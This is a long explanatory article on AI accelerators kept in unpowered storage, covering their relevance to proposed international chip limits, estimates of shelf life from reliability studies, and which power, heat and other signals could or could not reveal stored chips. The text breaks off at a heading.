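# AI accelerators stored without power: how long they last, what can be seen of them, and how they could be verified

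## What is a dormant stock of AI chips, and why does it matter to a limit on chips?

A dormant stock of AI chips is a quantity of AI accelerators that someone keeps powered off, openly or in secret. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Developers use thousands of accelerators to train AI models and then to run those models for customers. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own designs. Like most electronics, an accelerator can sit in a warehouse with the power off and run again later. While off, it draws no current, gives off no heat and does not respond over a network.

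Such stocks matter mainly because of proposals for international limits on AI. Slowing the development of the strongest systems requires something countable to limit, and chips are the obvious candidate because they are expensive, specialised and hard to replace with ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world. The estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an American–Chinese agreement to pause frontier AI.

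### The hardware, and how to count it

The smallest form of accelerator a warehouse might hold is the module, which is one processor on a mount. In most leading designs, stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are packaged beside the processor. To be of much use, a module needs a server with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. The usual server for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds eight modules. Nvidia's own version is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*).

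Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, ships mostly as whole racks. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), a newsletter article on a venture investor's site, reports that one GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors in 18 liquid-cooled trays, plus nine trays of switches that join the 72 chips into a single machine. The rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts when running and weighs nearly 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) when crated. The 72 accelerator modules would fit on a few shelves and account for about $3.4 million of the rack's price of about $5 million, or roughly two thirds. A holder who kept only the modules would need to get the rest of the machine before using them.

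Since chips differ so much in power, a simple count says little. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group, calculates as follows:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio comes from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. Parshall's figures put an eight-chip Nvidia B200 server at about 18 H100-equivalents, or 2.25 per chip. A GB300 rack has 72 chips, which are refreshed B200s. If each rates the same as a B200, the rack holds 72 × 2.25 = 162 H100-equivalents.

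### What a limit would have to cover

A stock limit is an agreed ceiling on how many AI chips a state or company may hold, running or not. None is in force as of December 2026. Export controls govern sales across borders but don't limit how many chips an owner may keep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft treaty that would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, though it notes that the political will for this does not yet exist. Under another proposal, Plan A, each side would declare its computing power and inspectors would count chips. A ceiling requires knowing how many chips there are, whether it applies to everything a country owns or only to what it keeps outside monitored buildings.

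Switched-off chips should count toward the limit because its purpose is to bound what a holder *could* do, and a switched-off chip in a finished rack lacks only electricity, cooling and a network connection. If only running chips counted, a holder over the limit could comply by switching some off, then exceed it again by switching them back on. However, counting switched-off chips also brings a lot of harmless inventory under inspection, including goods in transit and equipment waiting for a delayed building.

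Parshall divides the checking of such an agreement into two tasks, using terms from arms control. *Correctness* means that the chips inspectors know about are doing what their owner declared. *Completeness* means that inspectors know about all the chips that could train a model. If a country declares 500,000 accelerators at twenty sites, inspectors can visit every site, count the machines, read the logs and confirm that every chip is doing permitted work, but still not know whether another 50,000 are in crates elsewhere. Dormant chips are almost entirely a completeness problem, because a chip that computes nothing has no workload to examine. If the holder was required to declare dormant chips and did not, they form a hidden stock.

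The danger of a hidden stock is breakout, in which a party quickly begins forbidden use of chips that it had concealed or that an agreement had restricted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses "breakout" to mean a secret advance during a pause in AI development, and measures the danger by how long the other side has to respond.

A follower with more chips catches up sooner. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the better-equipped follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real country, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. If the extra chips were hidden, the leader would still plan for 12 months, because the declaration would omit them.

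A declared dormant stock also poses a risk. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, distinguishes the risk of a covert project from the risk that the deal breaks down, and rates breakdown as the bigger and more neglected risk. If the agreement collapses, the owner of a declared stock can immediately start installing the chips in the open. A complete declaration doesn't prevent this, but it does let the other side know how much hardware to expect.

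### Amazon's warehouses

Large dormant stocks already exist, for reasons unrelated to treaties. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal emails, that Amazon was receiving Nvidia racks faster than it could plug them in. According to a retelling of that report, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used to take ownership of racks only after they were finished and delivered to a data centre. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership earlier and stores the racks in "intermediary" warehouses until the final site is ready. According to the emails, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that.

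*Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reports that some sites had floor space for more racks but too little power to turn them on, and that a team inside AWS had no "clear forecasted path" for installing the new arrivals. Amazon's spokesperson called the storage of finished racks "best business practice". *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a German summary of the same report, adds that the company regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites and denies that it lacks an overall plan for installing the racks. Both accounts can be true, since Amazon may have a plan that one of its teams has not seen.

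To turn the dollars into chips takes a rack price. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) confirms that Amazon's GB300 service runs on the 72-chip rack. Data Gravity reviewed purchase orders from August 2026 and found a price of just under $5.0 million. At $5.0 million:

- August: $5 billion ÷ $5.0 million = 1,000 racks, and 1,000 × 72 = 72,000 chips.
- Each later month: $3 billion ÷ $5.0 million = 600 racks, and 600 × 72 = 43,200 chips.

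Those orders were small, and a buyer of Amazon's size probably pays less. Nvidia has never confirmed list prices, and published figures vary widely. Epoch AI cites a $3 million estimate from HSBC analysts and a reported $3.7 to $4 million each for racks that Apple bought. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites a source who puts the GB300 rack at $6 to $6.5 million.

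| Price per rack | Basis | $5 billion buys | $3 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.0 million | HSBC estimate, in Epoch AI | 1,667 racks, 120,000 chips | 1,000 racks, 72,000 chips |
| $4.0 million | top of Apple's reported price, in Epoch AI | 1,250 racks, 90,000 chips | 750 racks, 54,000 chips |
| $5.0 million | purchase orders, in Data Gravity | 1,000 racks, 72,000 chips | 600 racks, 43,200 chips |
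| $6.5 million | top of the range in Tom's Hardware | 769 racks, 55,400 chips | 462 racks, 33,200 chips |

These are expected deliveries. The number of racks in storage on a given day depends on how long each one waits, which nobody outside Amazon knows. If every rack spent two months in a warehouse, steady deliveries of 600 a month would keep 1,200 racks, or 86,400 chips, unpowered at any time.

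The thousand GB300 racks Amazon expected in August would come to about 162,000 H100-equivalents, at 162 per rack. That is around 1% of the world total in January 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million. A forbidden project might need much less. Parshall calculates that roughly 20,000 H100s, running continuously for two years, could train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the size at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training outright. About 123 GB300 racks would supply that much computing power, about an eighth of the number Amazon expected in August.

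Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also described the risk of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" and called it his problem today, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs*. How common this is across the industry is unclear. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI business, believes that most GPUs are now in inventory. Zitron infers this from the gap between what companies buy and the AI data centres that appear to be running. The gap may be real, but Zitron could be wrong about its size. Epoch AI, which publishes the best public count, aims to track chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online, so its count cannot show how many are in storage. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025)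 also allows for a delay between Amazon's acquiring chips and installing them, but does not say how long it is.

### Why owners keep chips dark

The most obvious reason to store chips is that power is late, followed closely by scarcity. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都"缺电"，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site (龙, 2026), reports that Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installation, which left the supplier to finance it until then. Amazon reportedly gave up that advantage because a rival might otherwise take the hardware. Operators also keep spares, since parts fail and a replacement may take months to arrive. Dealers may hold stock for resale, which has lately paid off. The same article reports strong rental prices even for the A100, a chip from 2020.

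Export controls give buyers another reason to stockpile chips. Nvidia made several reduced versions of its chips for China, and according to Epoch AI's chronology, the US government banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. None had been on sale for much more than a year when it was banned. A Chinese buyer who had seen this happen would have good reason to order more chips than it could install while sales were still allowed. Some holders may also want chips that no one else knows about, to use after an agreement restricts everyone else.

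Storing AI chips is expensive. A $5 million rack written down evenly over five years loses about $83,000 a month, before interest. The lost income is larger, since the B200 rented for about $6 an hour in October 2026, and 72 of them rented out full-time would bring in over $300,000 a month. A commercial owner therefore wants to start using the chips as soon as power is available, whereas a government preparing for breakout might accept the loss for years, provided the hardware survives storage that long. Even so, a long stay in storage is weak evidence of bad intent, because grid connections that run years late can keep commercial owners waiting too.

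Stored chips look the same whatever the reason for storing them. A crate that entered a warehouse because a substation was behind schedule can become a hedge against next year's export rules, and then part of a hidden stock when its owner leaves it off a declaration, all without anyone touching it. Labels may not help either. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a US Department of Justice press release of March 2026, describes an alleged scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, which no court has yet tested, the real servers had left in unmarked boxes, and the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place for inspection. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

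## How long do accelerators last in an ordinary warehouse?

An accelerator kept switched off in a dry, temperate warehouse will probably still work after ten years. That estimate rests on tests of simpler chips, some stored for more than 20 years, because current accelerators are too new to have their own record. Damp is the main danger. The parts likely to fail sooner, such as batteries and flash drives, cost little compared with the accelerator modules, which make up about two thirds of the price of a GB300 rack. Ageing is therefore a small risk for someone who hides chips for three or four years, and the arrival of newer chips would probably reduce their value more than corrosion would.

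### Wear that stops when the power goes off

Much of what wears out a chip in a data centre needs current, voltage or heat. Electromigration, for example, happens in the chip's wiring, where the finest metal lines are over a thousand times thinner than a human hair. Electrons flowing through a line push its metal atoms along. Over years, a gap opens where atoms have left and a bump forms where they collect. The gap can break the circuit, and the bump can touch a neighbouring line and short it. Heat speeds this up because hot atoms move more easily. A chip stored without power carries no current, so electromigration doesn't occur.

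Transistors age because of voltage. A transistor is a switch, and the voltage that turns it on acts across an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. Because the layer is so thin, the electric field in it is very strong, and over time some charge gets trapped there. The trapped charge shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches, which usually slows it down, until some calculation no longer finishes within one tick of the chip's clock. A chip stored without power has no such field, and some of the charge already trapped leaks away.

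Thermal cycling damages the solder joints. Silicon expands by about three millionths of its length per degree, and the circuit board below it by roughly five times as much, so heating bends the joints between them and cooling bends them back. After enough cycles, the joints crack. The product brief for a card version of the H100, by NVIDIA (2022), gives a qualification temperature of 87 °C for the processor. A busy chip may heat up from a room temperature of 20 °C to 87 °C many times, a swing of 67 degrees. The temperature in an unheated warehouse might vary by 30 degrees over a year, which still strains the joints, but less.

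The heat from running a chip does help in one way, by drying it out. In *Failure Analysis for the Dual Input Quad NAND Gate CD4011*, a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, Sorensen (2004) explains that consumer electronics get hot often enough to drive moisture off the chip's surface, whereas military electronics sit cold for years and then have to work the first time. A hidden stock of accelerators would be closer to the military case.

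### Ageing that continues without power

The plastic around a chip keeps out liquid water but not water vapour, which passes through it fairly quickly and collects wherever the layers of the package have not bonded perfectly. This moisture does little on its own, but it weakens the bond between layers, and they can separate when the package heats up again.

Moisture also makes corrosion possible. Traces of chlorine or fluorine left over from manufacturing, or carried in by polluted air, dissolve in the moisture and turn it into a weak electrolyte that attacks exposed metal. *Electronic components* (2017), part of an International Electrotechnical Commission standard on storing semiconductors, lists broken connections, short circuits and dendrites (branching metal growths) among the results. Keeping moisture out is the main way to prevent this damage.

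Solder joints change even when they are dry. Solder is mostly tin, which bonds to the copper or nickel beneath it by reacting to form a thin, brittle layer of compound. This layer keeps growing after the joint has cooled because atoms continue to move across the boundary, but growth slows as the layer thickens and the atoms have further to travel. The thickness grows roughly with the square root of time, so a layer that adds one micrometre in its first five years needs 20 years in total to add two. If copper leaves faster than tin replaces it, small voids also form. A thick or porous layer cracks more easily when someone drops the crate or when the chip heats up for the first time in years. The layers grow much faster in a running chip because it is hot.

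Pure tin plating often contains internal stress, which can squeeze out hair-thin crystals, called tin whiskers, for years at room temperature. If a whisker reaches the next contact, it shorts the circuit when the power comes on. IEC advises storage managers to consider this risk for contacts whose finish contains no gold or palladium.

Epoxy and rubber harden with age because oxygen and leftover curing agents slowly add links between their long molecules, and because softening additives evaporate. The epoxy under a processor then cushions the solder joints less well, and a rubber seal may no longer fill its groove. These faults don't matter in storage but can show up when the machine warms up or when coolant enters the loop.

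Chips with smaller features may age worse in storage. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the ageing of electronics in nuclear weapons, which spend decades mostly unpowered. Its report, *Electronic Materials Aging* (2020), points out that atoms may drift about as far over decades as a metal layer is thick. The same drift would hardly matter in older chips with thicker wiring. Designers can allow for this, but makers of commercial chips have little reason to plan for 30 years in storage.

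### Which parts fail first

The parts in a stored server or rack have very different shelf lives. The figures below for batteries, capacitors and thermal paste are typical engineering estimates, and the exact life depends on the model.

| Part | What limits its life on the shelf | Cheap to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Damp between the package's layers, ageing solder joints | No, it is the accelerator |
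| HBM | The same, with many more tiny joints | No, it shares the processor's package |
| Firmware chip | Slow loss of stored charge | Yes, for someone with the right software and tools |
| Circuit board | Corrosion, tin whiskers | Sometimes; technicians can repair small faults |
| Capacitors | Drying and chemical change, mainly in types with liquid inside | Usually, by swapping the power supply |
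| Clock battery | Self-discharge over about ten years | Yes, for a dollar or two |
| Flash drives | Loss of charge, which corrupts data | Yes, compared with the rest of the server |
| Thermal paste | Drying and separation | Yes, a few dollars and some labour |
| Connectors | Dust, tarnish, corrosion under thin gold plating | Usually; cleaning is often enough |
| Liquid-cooling loop | Hardened seals, corrosion, leftover coolant | Seals and hoses yes, cold plates less so |

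Whether the stock is worth anything depends on the processor and HBM, since only a specialised factory can separate them. HBM holds data only while it has power, so it has no data to lose in storage. Its weakness is mechanical, because each stack consists of many thin slices of silicon with thousands of small connections between them, and one bad connection can spoil part of the memory or the whole module.

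Flash drives have the shortest official limits. A flash cell stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away, and the drive can refresh it only while switched on. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* notes that the industry standard requires enterprise drives to hold data for only three months at 40 °C. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article for owners of its servers, advises powering up drives that hold user data every two and a half months, for at least three weeks. The three-month figure applies to a drive that has used up its rated number of writes, and a new drive keeps its data much longer. The owner can also reinstall anything a new drive loses, although Dell warns that some drives may develop faults as well as lose data.

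The same leakage could in principle disable an accelerator by corrupting its firmware, the built-in software that starts the card. The H100 card stores its firmware in a separate one-megabyte memory chip. IEC recommends storing programmable chips blank where the manufacturer allows it, and otherwise testing their contents when they are taken out of storage. The owner of a finished card can hardly store it blank, but could keep a copy of the firmware and the equipment to rewrite it. This repair would be fiddly but inexpensive, and rarely necessary if the retention tests that chip makers run at high temperature are a fair guide.

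Capacitors smooth the supply of current. Most of those beside a processor are ceramic and lose a few per cent of their capacity with each tenfold increase in age, though heating can reverse the loss. Larger ones in power supplies may contain a liquid that dries out and an oxide film that slowly degrades. A capacitor with a degraded film can draw too much current and fail if it receives the full voltage at once. Technicians avoid this by raising the voltage gradually or replacing the power supply.

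The cooling system needs more preparation for storage. According to Lenovo's *Environmental specifications*, its GB300 NVL72 rack ships with pressurised nitrogen inside, which keeps out air and moisture. A rack that has already run contains coolant, and its owner would have to drain and dry the rack before long storage or keep the coolant from freezing. The seals may need replacing after some years, but many suppliers sell this kind of plumbing, and getting it doesn't depend on access to restricted chips.

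Storing modules alone avoids most of these problems, because the owner can buy the other parts fresh later.

### The 12 months on a dry bag

Chip makers ship many parts in sealed bags with a date that implies a minimum life of only 12 months. The date marks how long the bag protects an unsoldered part from one kind of accident, and is not an expiry date for the part itself.

A chip package stored for months in damp air absorbs water. If it is then soldered to a board, the soldering oven heats it to around 240 °C within minutes. The water turns to steam, and the pressure can split the package's layers or crack its plastic, which engineers call popcorning. To prevent this, the manufacturer dries the part and seals it in a moisture-barrier bag with a drying agent and a card that changes colour if damp gets in.

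The rules come from the standard J-STD-033. Its current edition, IPC/JEDEC's *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture, Reflow, and Process Sensitive Devices* (2018), gives its purpose as soldering without damage and specifies a shelf life of at least 12 months from the date the bag is sealed. Many bags last longer. For example, the data sheet for a small wireless module, Texas Instruments' *CC2651R3SIPA* (2022), lists 24 months. After that period, a factory can usually bake the part dry and solder it as normal.

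The 12 months have no bearing on how long a finished accelerator module will work, because the module has already been through the soldering oven. Nobody will heat it to 240 °C again unless a soldered part needs replacing, and the repairer can then bake the board dry first, at a temperature its other parts can stand.

The IEC storage standard, IEC 62435, also uses twelve months, but as the point at which storage begins to count as "long-term". Four of its parts cover principles, deterioration, data and storage in general, and five more cover particular products such as bare chips and finished packages. It was written for industries such as railways and aviation, where equipment stays in use after its chips are no longer sold and some systems need spares for 40 years or more. IEC considers the technical risks of storage fairly low if the owner controls the environment closely. It also reports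 no known failure mechanism that would compromise packages with properly melted solder balls if they stay dry in a normal warehouse. This is encouraging because most accelerators use solder balls or bumps, but the standard doesn't guarantee that parts will work after storage.

Old rules on stored chips were stricter than the evidence justified. Until 1995, the US military required chips more than three years old to be electrically retested. It has since dropped the rule and now forbids age limits on component orders. In *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, a study for the chip maker Texas Instruments, Madsen (2008) complains that the industry scraps many good chips each year only because they have been stored for two years.

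### What server makers allow

Current AI servers tolerate a wide range of conditions when switched off. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NB3RT* (2026) is the data sheet for a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and GIGABYTE's *TO86-SD1-AA05* covers one with eight B200s. The limits for these two machines and the Lenovo rack are as follows.

| Machine | Temperature when off | Relative humidity when off |
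|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, eight B300s | −40 to 60 °C | 5 to 95% |
| GIGABYTE, eight B200s | −40 to 60 °C | 20 to 95% |
| Lenovo, GB300 rack without coolant | −40 to 70 °C | none stated |
| Lenovo, GB300 rack with purified water | 5 to 70 °C | none stated |

For a rack that contains PG25, a mixture of water and about 25% antifreeze, Lenovo gives a minimum temperature of 10 °C (14 °F), but 14 °F is −10 °C. The colder figure makes more sense because antifreeze should make the limit lower than for plain water, not higher.

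Almost any warehouse in an inhabited place stays within these temperatures. The humidity limits are also wide, but they apply only if no water condenses on the equipment. Condensation is most likely when a cold crate enters a warm building. IBM's *Acclimation*, a page of instructions for its servers, recommends leaving equipment in its shipping bag to warm up for up to 48 hours.

None of these ranges comes with a time limit, so an owner shouldn't assume that a server can be left at 60 °C and 95% humidity for ten years. The ranges describe what the machine can stand, mostly in transit and between installations. In a planning guide for a general-purpose rack, Dell does set a limit for some of the cheap parts. It tells customers not to leave disks, flash drives and batteries without power for more than six months, since this can affect their warranty and lifespan.

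An owner can do better than the limits at little expense. Madsen found that a standard barrier bag keeps its contents dry enough for 32 months and a long-term bag for more than five years, after which someone has to repack the parts. Drying the air inside bags or cabinets also takes far less equipment than controlling the climate of a whole building, and the building's equipment might be visible from outside.

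### Eighty years, by the humidity formula

Engineers test how well packages resist damp by keeping them at 85 °C and 85% humidity, often for 1,000 hours. Such weather exists nowhere on Earth, as *Characterizing the Natural Temperature and Humidity Environment Severity* (2017) observes. To translate the test into years of ordinary conditions, they commonly use a formula from 1986. Peck, in *Comprehensive Model for Humidity Testing Correlation*, fitted it to 61 published results on chips in epoxy packages:

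life is proportional to RH<sup>−n</sup> × exp(E ÷ kT)

Here RH is the relative humidity, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10<sup>−5</sup> electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The exponent n expresses how strongly life depends on humidity, and the activation energy E expresses how strongly it depends on temperature. Peck's best fit was n = 2.66 and E = 0.79 eV, and engineers often round n to 2.7.

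Take a warehouse at 25 °C and 50% humidity. The ratio of life there to life in the test is the product of two factors:

- Humidity: (85 ÷ 50)<sup>2.7</sup> = 4.19
- Temperature: exp[(0.79 ÷ 8.617 × 10<sup>−5</sup>) × (1 ÷ 298.15 − 1 ÷ 358.15)] = 173

Multiplying them gives a factor of about 720. By this formula, 1,000 hours in the test chamber do as much damage as 720,000 hours in the warehouse, or a little over 80 years. The result depends heavily on the climate. At 35 °C and 80% humidity, which a tropical port might have in its hot season, the factor falls to 75, and the same test corresponds to less than nine years of storage.

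The 80-year figure is not a reliable estimate of how long an H100 lasts, because Peck's data describe the corrosion of aluminium wiring in small epoxy packages under voltage. Accelerators use mostly copper wiring, in a large package that joins the processor and several stacks of memory, and they would be more likely to fail at a joint or between two layers than in an aluminium line. The formula also does not cover whiskers, hardened seals or brittle solder. Its accuracy is uncertain even for corrosion, since according to JASON most ageing processes in electronics follow more complicated temperature rules, and simple ones can give the wrong lifetime.

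The formula also predicts the median, the time by which half of the parts have failed. Peck warns against using it for the earliest failures, which come from badly made parts and made up 10% of some published samples. Passing the test does not mean that every chip survived. When the test was new, the usual requirement was that no more than 10% fail in 1,000 hours.

Some of the errors make the predicted lifetime too short. A stored chip has no voltage to drive the corrosion, so its aluminium should last longer than the formula implies. Peck also had no epoxy results from below 50% humidity and suspected that life in very dry air, below about 30%, is longer than predicted. The calculation is good evidence that ordinary corrosion is slow in a dry warehouse, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular machine will last.

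### Chips that people took out of storage

Tests of old stock are better evidence than a formula, though the chips tested were small and simple. The test that Sorensen analysed is the most useful because it recorded electrical failures and its chips were already soldered to cards, as they would be in an accelerator module. The US Army stored 1,200 basic logic chips without power in missile containers in Florida, Alaska and Arizona and on a supply ship. After four and a half years, eight of them (0.67%) had failed.

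Seven of the eight had spent time on the ship, which suggests that warm or humid air caused most of the damage. In nearly all of the failed chips, the bare aluminium pads where gold wires join the chip had corroded, but the wiring under its protective coating had not. Storage may not have caused all of this corrosion, because Sorensen also opened ten chips of the same type that had failed their initial inspection, and five of those had corroded pads too. Leading accelerators connect to their packages through solder bumps surrounded by epoxy, so this exact fault is unlikely in them.

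Much older chips have also held up well. Casasnovas and White examined 92 commercial chips that had been in uncontrolled storage, some for 28 years (*Commercial Plastic Encapsulated Microcircuits for Naval Aviation Applications*). Two (2.2%) showed corrosion, and both were 28 years old. McCluskey, Hakim and colleagues reviewed five studies of samples up to 28 years old from storage sites around the world (*Reliability assessment of electronic components exposed to long-term non-operating conditions*, 1998). The plastic-packaged chips survived regardless of storage conditions, but some of the circuit boards had deteriorated. This matters for a finished server because it has large boards and thousands of parts.

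Texas Instruments has studied the shelf life of its chips several times since 1998. Madsen's 2008 study covered 20 types of chip that had spent two to 17 years in warehouses below 40 °C and 90% humidity, and found no failure mechanism that would make them unreliable. In 2021, Smith, Lange and colleagues tested 56 batches that were 10 to 21 years old, from warehouses below 30 °C and 80% humidity (*Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*). They soldered 483 chips without a failure. None of the humidity cards in the sealed bags had changed colour, so a good bag may last much longer than its official 32 months.

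This is weaker evidence for accelerators than it first appears. The company sells chips, so it benefits if customers accept old ones, and it used the results to justify dropping its own limits on storage time. More importantly, most of the work was about whether old chips can still be soldered, and the chips in a finished module already are. Smith and colleagues give no electrical failure rate. Even no failures among 483 chips would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%.

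None of these studies tested an AI accelerator or anything much like one. The largest chip in the 2021 study had 104 contacts, while an accelerator package has thousands. Chips with HBM beside the processor first went on sale in the mid-2010s, and the H100 only began shipping in 2022, so neither can have a 20-year storage result yet. Better-designed trials would help with shorter periods. *Long-term dormant storage of microelectronic components* (1979) analysed earlier storage data on two devices and found the records too poor to show any ageing trend.

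A small failure rate for chips can become a large one for machines with many parts. If a module behaved like one of Sorensen's chips, it would have a 0.67% chance of failing in four and a half years, and a stock of 72,000 modules, about as many as Amazon expected in August 2026, would lose around 480. If each module instead contained 100 parts with that same chance of failure, any one of which could stop it working, the share of modules with at least one dead part would be 1 − 0.9933<sup>100</sup>, or about 49%. The second case is too pessimistic, since most of the eight failures came from a single bad location and many faults are repairable. Even so, the number of parts is why ten years is a reasonable guess for accelerators and 30 is not.

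The experts are doubtful about much longer periods. JASON calls reliable performance after 40 to 60 years of unmonitored storage a difficult and "perhaps unrealistic" goal. However, nuclear weapons need nearly every part to work on the first attempt, while the owner of hidden accelerators could lose a tenth of them and still have most of the computing power, especially with some spare boards and power supplies.

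JASON recommends checking stored systems at regular intervals, and such an owner could track how the stock is ageing by testing only a sample. If 60 modules chosen at random all work, the failure rate across the stock is probably below 5%, because at a rate of 5% the chance of all 60 working would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or less than one in twenty. For H100s, one eight-module server drawing about 10 kilowatts could test all 60 in eight batches.

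## What can be seen of stored chips from outside the building?

From outside, a building full of stored accelerators looks like any other warehouse. Most methods for finding a secret data centre look for its electricity supply or for the heat, noise and equipment that come with using power, but a crated chip uses none. Occasionally testing a sample of the chips takes no more power than one or two forklift chargers. Storage still leaves traces such as deliveries, guards and insurance, but stored medicines and phones leave much the same ones, so the best lead is usually a person who knows what is in the crates.

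### Signals that depend on power

Electricity use is the most direct sign of a running site. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s while it trained a language model. It drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, well below its rated maximum of 10.2, and 1.86 kilowatts when it was on but had no work to do. A stock of 100,000 H100s would fill 12,500 such servers, which gives:

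- Training: 12,500 × 7.92 kW = 99 megawatts
- Idle: 12,500 × 1.86 kW = 23 megawatts
- Unplugged: zero

The 99 megawatts don't include cooling or the network that joins the servers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows about 150 megawatts for the same number of chips with their supporting equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) equates 6 megawatts with about 5,500 American homes, and at that ratio 99 megawatts would supply about 90,000 homes. A warehouse of 10,000 square metres typically averages less than 100 kilowatts for its lights, offices and forklifts, about a thousandth of the power used by the running chips.

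"Idle" is a misleading word for stored chips, because a crated server draws no power, while an idle cluster still draws nearly a quarter of its training load. Even a server that is off but plugged in uses a little power, because a small management computer inside it keeps running so that staff can control the machine over a network.

Training also produces a recognisable pattern of power use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) plots the power draw of eight H100 servers training a large language model together. The plot is close to a square wave, with regular drops across all eight servers at once. Some drops come when the servers stop to compare partial results or pass on updates to the model. A power meter can detect this pattern only while the chips are calculating.

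A supply of 100 megawatts needs high-voltage lines and a substation. Satellites can photograph these large outdoor structures, and the utility has to know about them. A warehouse needs only the same kind of local connection as its neighbours.

Running chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which has to be released outside the building, where thermal satellites can look for warm spots. According to NVIDIA, one eight-chip H100 server moves 1,105 cubic feet of air a minute with its fans at 80%, so 12,500 servers, holding 100,000 chips, would move about 6,500 cubic metres a second. Thermal satellites are also getting sharper. Teague and colleagues compare Landsat-8, whose thermal images resolve about 100 metres, with the commercial HotSat-2, which resolves 3.5 metres by day or night. Higher resolution does not help detect chips stored in crates, because unpowered chips settle at the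 temperature of the air around them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, identifies cooling equipment as the feature that best distinguishes data centres from other buildings. A site running 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, which takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look. Crated chips draw no power, so even a large number of them can be stored without cooling towers.

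Fibre links are a weaker sign, even when a site is running. A data centre that serves customers or trains a model jointly with other sites needs heavy data connections, and laying the cables requires digging trenches. But offices and factories have fibre too, and a thick cable looks much like a thin one from the street. Crated chips exchange no data, so a building that stores them needs no more than a warehouse's ordinary business line.

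Chips stored without power give off no radio emissions, because these come from rapidly changing currents in electronic circuits. Even from running chips, the emissions are kept faint by metal cases and interference rules, so a receiver generally has to be close, and it will pick up similar noise from other equipment nearby. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, which continue during storage because guards, carriers and managers still have to talk to each other. Koopmanschap and Barten list signals intelligence among the detection methods but don't estimate how small a site it could find.

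Noise comes from fans, cooling machinery and transformers. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* rates the sound power of a single H100 server at 97 decibels in a room at 25 °C and requires protective equipment for people working near it. Transformers add a steady hum at twice the mains frequency, 100 hertz in Europe and 120 in North America. Other electrical equipment makes the same tone, so very little can be identified from the hum alone. A warehouse has perhaps one small transformer outside, which hums whether or not accelerators are stored there.

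All of this assumes that the chips are in crates in a separate building. An owner could instead leave them installed in a finished data centre and turn off the power. Photographs would still show the substation and cooling plant, so an inspector would know where to go, but not whether the halls were full or empty. Amazon's warehouses are an intermediate case because they are near the racks' final sites. A large data centre waiting for its grid connection is a fair hint that hardware is accumulating nearby, but it doesn't show which building the hardware is in.

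### 100,000 chips on pallets

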